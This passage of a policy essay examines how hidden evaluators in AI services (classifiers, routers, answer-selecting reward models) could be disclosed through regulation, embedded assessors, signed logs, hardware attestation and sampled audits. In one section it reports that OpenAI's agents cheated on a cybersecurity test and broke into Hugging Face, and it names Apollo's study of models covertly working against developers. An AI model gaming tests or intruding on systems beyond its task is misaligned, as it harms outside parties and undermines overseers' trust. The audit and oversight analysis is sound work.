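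The code's safety chapter covers the same high-risk models. It lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs among the possible safeguards, and signatories report their safeguards to the AI Office. Such a report should include a classifier that blocks requests about biological weapons, but not a reward model that picks the better-written of two eulogies, unless someone argues that the reward model affects a severe risk.

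The American state laws have the same limitation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. It lets them redact trade secrets. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar focus. Both laws could lead a company to describe a gate against cyberattacks. They probably wouldn't cover ChatGPT's switch for emotional conversations, because they don't count a user's distress as a catastrophe. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, but not until 2028.

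*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary scorecard with a broader scope, scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information. The average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

None of the 100 indicators is about routers or selectors, so a company could score 100 without mentioning a reward model that picks its answers. "Benchmarked inference" covers "the compute and time required for model inference" on a specified task and specified hardware, but a company could report the figures for a single attempt. Other indicators cover the system prompt and the safeguards in a developer's own products, and a safety classifier would belong under safeguards. Another covers how often the company enforces its usage policy,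 but enforcement figures would leave out every request that a classifier checked and passed.

One existing indicator measures whether the company discloses the quantization of the model it serves through its five largest distribution channels. Replacing "quantization" with "any component that chooses among answers" would be an easy way to make the indicator cover selectors in each channel.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Would it reveal a selector or router? | Would it reveal a gate? | Who would find out? |
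|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation duties | Apply now, with extra time for older models | Possibly, under Annex XI | Possibly, under Annex XI | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU code's safety chapter | Voluntary, for high-risk models | Only if it bears on a severe risk | Yes, if it guards against one | AI Office |
| Transparency index | Voluntary, last published in December 2025 | No | In part | Everyone |
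| California's SB 53 | In force | Unlikely | Probably, if it guards against catastrophe | Everyone, after redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Unlikely | Probably, if it guards against catastrophe | Everyone, after redactions |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Only if the audit extends beyond catastrophic risk | Probably | The auditor first |

These instruments miss selectors mostly because they describe models rather than services. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the index scored o3 for OpenAI. It didn't score ChatGPT, the service through which most people would have used o3. A full and accurate account of o3 could therefore still leave out what happens to a ChatGPT user's question.

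### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

People with access to the inside of an AI service could see which evaluators it runs. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. OpenAI calls these people "assessors", which is clearer because "evaluators" can also mean software that scores answers.

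On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. It acknowledged that no standards existed for what such assessors should see or how they should report it. Accenture has other business with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such ties.

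Publication was harder to agree on than access. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what assessors could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees got company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can redact customer data, legally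 privileged information and some details of model architecture.

That last category could matter a great deal for selectors. A company might argue that it covers a reward model that ranks finished answers, though such a model isn't part of the language model's architecture in the usual sense. METR could at least tell the public about the dispute, because it is allowed to describe the nature of a redaction and say whether it thinks the redaction was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Only METR has this top level of access so far. Assessors at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels need Anthropic's permission to publish.

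OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and involves four groups. According to a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access can include source code and monitoring systems. Source code would show whether a selector exists. But OpenAI's description of the initial focus, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", which leaves out answers to paying customers.

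| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six weeks of access, starting in early December, are not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. That list could be useful to someone looking for a selector even if OpenAI declined the request, because it would show that an assessor had asked.

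Apollo Research has a six-person team at OpenAI for four months, with what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". One term, quoted by thezvi, bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a reward model picks ChatGPT's answers, Apollo would have to find the code or logs, or get OpenAI to confirm it, before publishing that. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so publicly.

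The arrangement was already in dispute by early December. Alex Meinke of Apollo claimed that OpenAI had reduced the audit's scope to part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so it's hard to judge who is right.

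None of the assessments the two companies have announced is designed to count how often evaluators act on customers' requests. METR's team at Anthropic is best placed to make that count because it has the broadest access and can publish its conclusions.

### Two precedents for reading company records

METR has already worked through a large set of OpenAI's records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research, both safety groups, documented the incident, and METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Checking whether a reward model ran on a few thousand requests would be a much smaller job.

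But those records came from a test inside OpenAI, so they contained no customers' medical questions or business plans. OpenAI also had a strong reason to cooperate after a public incident. It has been more cautious since. METR wanted its new assessment to include a broad survey of misbehaviour, but the agreed scope is narrower, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote.

Redactions can weaken a published result, as a review of Anthropic shows. METR examined about 11 weeks of internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report this. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In the post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic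 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. The public still got the main finding, and a count of evaluator calls could likewise be published even if other details were redacted.

An assessor might not need the logs to learn whether an evaluator exists. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A design document and an interview with the engineer who runs the serving stack would probably be enough to establish whether Claude has a selector, but establishing how often it acts requires records.

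### Signed records and attested code

An assessor reading logs has to trust that the company wrote them honestly. As one safeguard, the serving stack could write a signed record each time a component runs, listing the component's name and version, what it did, how many candidates it compared and the time. It would add a hash of the previous entry and sign the result with a secret key. If anyone later deleted or changed an entry, the hashes would no longer match. Making an ordinary signature takes a fraction of a millisecond.

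The signature can't show that the stack wrote an entry every time it ran an evaluator. A company could run a reward model without recording it, and every signature in the log would still be valid. To rule this out, someone has to know which program was running.

Trusted hardware can provide that, through a kind of proof called attestation. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could build it:

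1. The processor and the graphics chip set aside a protected area of memory that even the company operating the server can't read or alter.
2. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the core of the operating system, which includes a program that checks the disk holding everything else.
3. The software inside the protected area creates an encryption key. The hardware issues a signed report that lets a customer verify both the software and the key.
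4. The customer compares the hashes with those of the published source code, then uses the key to communicate directly with the software inside.

The inference code has to be public for this to work, but the model's weights can stay private. The software checks the weights' hash, so customers know that a model name always refers to the same weights without being able to inspect them. Customers also have to trust the chip maker.

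Cai and colleagues measured the cost with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

The last row matters most to providers, because providers serve many customers at once and charge by the token. A 3% loss seems tolerable. But frontier models run across many chips that constantly exchange data, so their loss could be quite different.

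Attesting only the language model would not show customers whether a separate program had selected the answer they received. Suppose that customers connect to an ordinary program outside the protected area. That program could send a question to the attested model eight times, score the eight answers with a reward model and pass on the best one with its valid proof. The customer could confirm only that the advertised model wrote the answer.

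In the design Cai and colleagues describe, the customer's encrypted connection ends inside the protected area, which closes most of this gap. A router outside that area can't read the request, and a selector outside it can't read the drafts. Any evaluator that needs the text has to be in the attested code or receive the text from it, and someone who reads the code can see either arrangement. The company would then have to publish the code for its whole serving stack, or let an auditor read it in private and publish only the hash. A classifier's weights, like the model's, could stay secret.

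Attestation also shows what a program can do but not how often it does it. If a program decides whether to run best-of-16 based on what users ask, its hash is the same whether it does so on 1% of requests or half of them. The two methods are therefore strongest together, because attested code that writes a signed entry for every evaluator call would give a count that the company couldn't quietly change.

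### A study that would give a number

Nobody has to wait for new hardware to get a reasonable estimate. An auditor could draw a random sample of logged requests and trace each one through the serving stack. To estimate a share p to within a margin e at 95% confidence, the auditor needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e².

The required sample size, n, is largest when p = 0.5. With a margin of error e = 0.01, or one percentage point, n is then 9,604. This number is almost the same whether the service handles ten million requests a month or ten billion.

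The auditor should stratify the sample by surface, drawing separately from the app, the API and each cloud reseller. Suppose the app carries 70% of requests, the API 25% and the resellers together 5%. If the auditor took 3,200 requests from each of these three groups, the margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points for each group and 1.3 for the whole service, after weighting each group by its share of traffic. Getting within one point for every group would take about 28,800 requests in total.

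The same sample gives a smaller margin of error, in percentage points, for rarer evaluators. If a selector acts on 1% of requests, a sample of 9,604 would put its share between about 0.8% and 1.2%. The sample would be too small to give a precise estimate for something as rare as Fable 5's hidden safeguard, at 0.03% of traffic, because it would contain only roughly three cases, which would be consistent with any share from 0.006% to 0.09%. Estimating that share to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 115,000 requests, which would also be feasible if software read the log entries.

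A company with complete logs could simply count every call. The sample is there so that someone else can check the count, and the auditor would have to do more than read the entries:

- The auditor should choose the dates after they have passed, so that the company can't switch a selector off for the occasion. If the company doesn't log evaluator calls, it would have to start doing so first and keep the records for some months.
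- For each sampled request, the auditor should list every program that handled it and classify each by type and use. Probes and internal drafts would need written rules, or two auditors could get different totals from the same logs.
- The auditor should also work backwards, starting from the reward model's own records and looking for the customers' requests that led to each call. Accountants check in both directions for the same reason. Starting only from the customers' requests would miss a call that the company had left out of the main log.
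- Before the audit, the auditor should send a few hundred requests from ordinary accounts and later look for them in the logs. If the company had left out 1% of requests at random, 300 test requests would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

The last check helps with the weakness Hoque and colleagues found in token audits, where the provider supplies all the evidence. But a company that recognised the auditor's accounts could still log those requests properly and omit others. The study also wouldn't cover evaluators that other companies add to products built on the API.

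### What companies could object to

Privacy is a strong reason not to hand over conversations, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and businesses paste in contracts. But an auditor rarely needs the text. A log entry can show that a router scored a request and a reward model compared sixteen answers without revealing what the user wrote. An auditor who wants to follow text through the system can use the test requests, which contain only what the auditor wrote.

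Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Someone with knowledge of the labs' past dealings told Reuters that what the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an assessor needs to judge a model's risk. A rival would learn something from the number of attempts behind a Pro answer, and more from the selection rule. It would learn much less from knowing that a selector exists, since researchers have published many ways to build one. The company could give the auditor the exact settings and publish only how often the selector acts, perhaps a few months late or in bands such as "under 1%" and "1% to 10%".

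The remaining worry is misuse, because Anthropic argued that people can probe a safeguard they can see, and the same could apply to one they read about in a disclosure. This is a good reason to withhold a classifier's threshold or the exact topics it covers, but a weak one for withholding a total. Anthropic has already published that a classifier reads every request to Fable 5, so disclosing that again would tell an attacker nothing new.

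Publishing only totals would meet most of these concerns. For the 1,000 imagined requests, the whole disclosure could fit in a small table:

| Surface | Requests | Read by a safety classifier | Scored by a router | Answer chosen by a selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | 700 | 100% | 43% | 1.0% |
| API | 250 | 100% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Cloud resellers | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

This table would not let customers find their own conversations or competitors build a selector. A separate column for a very narrow safeguard might still expose it, so the company could include that safeguard in the total for all classifiers and describe it fully to the auditor. Researchers would still not know when the safeguard had weakened their answers.
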